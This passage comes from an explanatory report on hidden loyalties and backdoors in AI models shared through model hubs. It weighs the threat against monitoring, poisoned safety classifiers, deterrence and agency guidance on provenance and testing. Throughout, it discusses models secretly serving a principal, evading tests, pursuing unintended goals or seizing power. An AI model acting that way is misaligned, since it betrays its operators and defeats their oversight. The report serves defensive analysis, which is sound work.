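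Kwon and colleagues add that monitoring a deployed model can limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions, provided nobody has tampered with the monitor. They cite work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. Someone who uploads a file to a hub normally has no access to a company's monitor, so the danger of tampering comes mostly from insiders. A compromised monitor could also be a problem for a company that builds its product and its monitor from the same compromised model.

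#### Power

Kwon and colleagues point out that leading models already serve military personnel on classified networks, support targeting and help develop their own successors. This is a strong argument that tampering with those models would be dangerous, but it applies less to hubs, because a stranger's file would first have to get into the training of one of those models. Most products built on hub files have only the powers their operators give them. A coding agent with a company's credentials can do far more damage than the bicycle retailer's chatbot.

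The table shows which conditions each assessment examines and which it takes for granted.

| Assessment | Adoption | Transfer | Survival | Escape from testing | Power to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Assumes a widely used leading model | Treats broad loyalties as an open question | Cites earlier experiments | Examines four kinds of defense | Argues from military, scientific and coding uses |
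| Forethought | Assumes a leading company's own model | Proposes experiments | Proposes experiments | Main subject | Requires expert-level AI research |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Notes that attackers can't control the use of public data | Cites earlier experiments | Largely assumes it | Compares how easily testers could find each attack | Uses scenarios, some with more capable models |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Documents use at three companies | Assumes it | Assumes it | Argues that ordinary tests may miss differences | Argues from use inside corporate networks |

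The committees have the best evidence on adoption, but they studied openly branded models from large developers. The best evidence on testing comes from the researchers, who mostly had a leading company's internal training in mind. Multiplying probabilities from these separate settings would not give an estimate for an unknown uploader.

### Loyalty compared with misalignment

Some researchers think secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an attacker must get into the training process from outside to plant a secret loyalty, so a company can restrict access and look for traces in its logs. Misalignment can arise from the training itself, without an attacker.

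Investigators also have fewer possibilities to consider with a hidden loyalty than with misalignment, because a misaligned model could have almost any goal. Only so many governments, companies and powerful people are plausible principals, and testers can check for favoritism toward each. Kwon adds that a loyalty must pass to later models before it can lead to catastrophe, so companies can focus their monitoring on points where one model could influence another's training.

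An attacker can be deterred as well. A rational person will plant a loyalty only if

*B* > *cL*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *c* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that would follow. An employee could lose a career or go to prison, so even a moderate chance of detection might be enough. An attacker also has to make the model loyal in exactly the intended way, which is difficult if controlling a model's goals is difficult in general.

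These advantages have limits. A human attacker, unlike an ordinary training process, can learn which tests a company uses and adapt to them. A loyal model can also get help from its principal, who may have money, authority and access to other systems. Kwon acknowledges that checking for loyalty to even one principal takes a lot of work, because testers need many different situations and a way to tell favoritism from chance. The difficulty of controlling a model might not deter every attacker, since some might accept a 90% risk that the AI seizes power for itself in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

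Most of the defender's advantages shrink further on a hub. A developer who downloads a model has no logs from the process that made it. An anonymous uploader may lose only an account, which makes *L* very small. A list of principals also doesn't help with a tendency like Alder's, which serves nobody in particular. The argument is convincing for a well-secured AI company but much less so for shared files.

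### What security agencies advise

The most relevant government guidance, last updated in March 2026, comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It covers malicious changes that bias a model, damage its performance or add a backdoor, and warns that these can be hard to detect before testing.

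The agencies recommend getting models and data from reputable suppliers but treating everything from the web as untrusted. They advise organizations to test outside data on isolated systems before using it, ask for an AI bill of materials, and keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. Organizations should also repeat the tests over time and protect the reference data, since a comparison with tampered data is worthless. The agencies also note that a checksum can't reveal changes made before publication.

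The agencies also recommend preferring real data to generated data, because generation can introduce bias. They don't mention subliminal learning, but this advice would reduce exposure to it too. For important systems, they suggest training models on several datasets and comparing the results, so that a compromised dataset stands out. That would work less well if the same teacher had generated all the datasets, which is another reason to record the teacher's name.

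The agencies do not estimate how likely an attack through a hub is. They cite earlier joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but poisoning covers many kinds of tampering, so the reporting does not establish that anyone has spread a hidden disposition through a hub.

According to Markovic's summary of their guidance, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. Since a signature doesn't rule out a tendency that the publisher planted, companies also have to decide which publishers to trust. A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) therefore calls for trusted providers to develop open-weight models as well as hosted ones, and the House chairmen want an American alternative to Chinese models.

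Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from an independent source. Someone who has tampered with one vendor's model is less likely to have tampered with the others, though two vendors that build on the same base model would offer little extra protection. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend measures that don't require anyone to know whether a model is compromised, such as monitoring its actions and blocking harmful ones while it runs.
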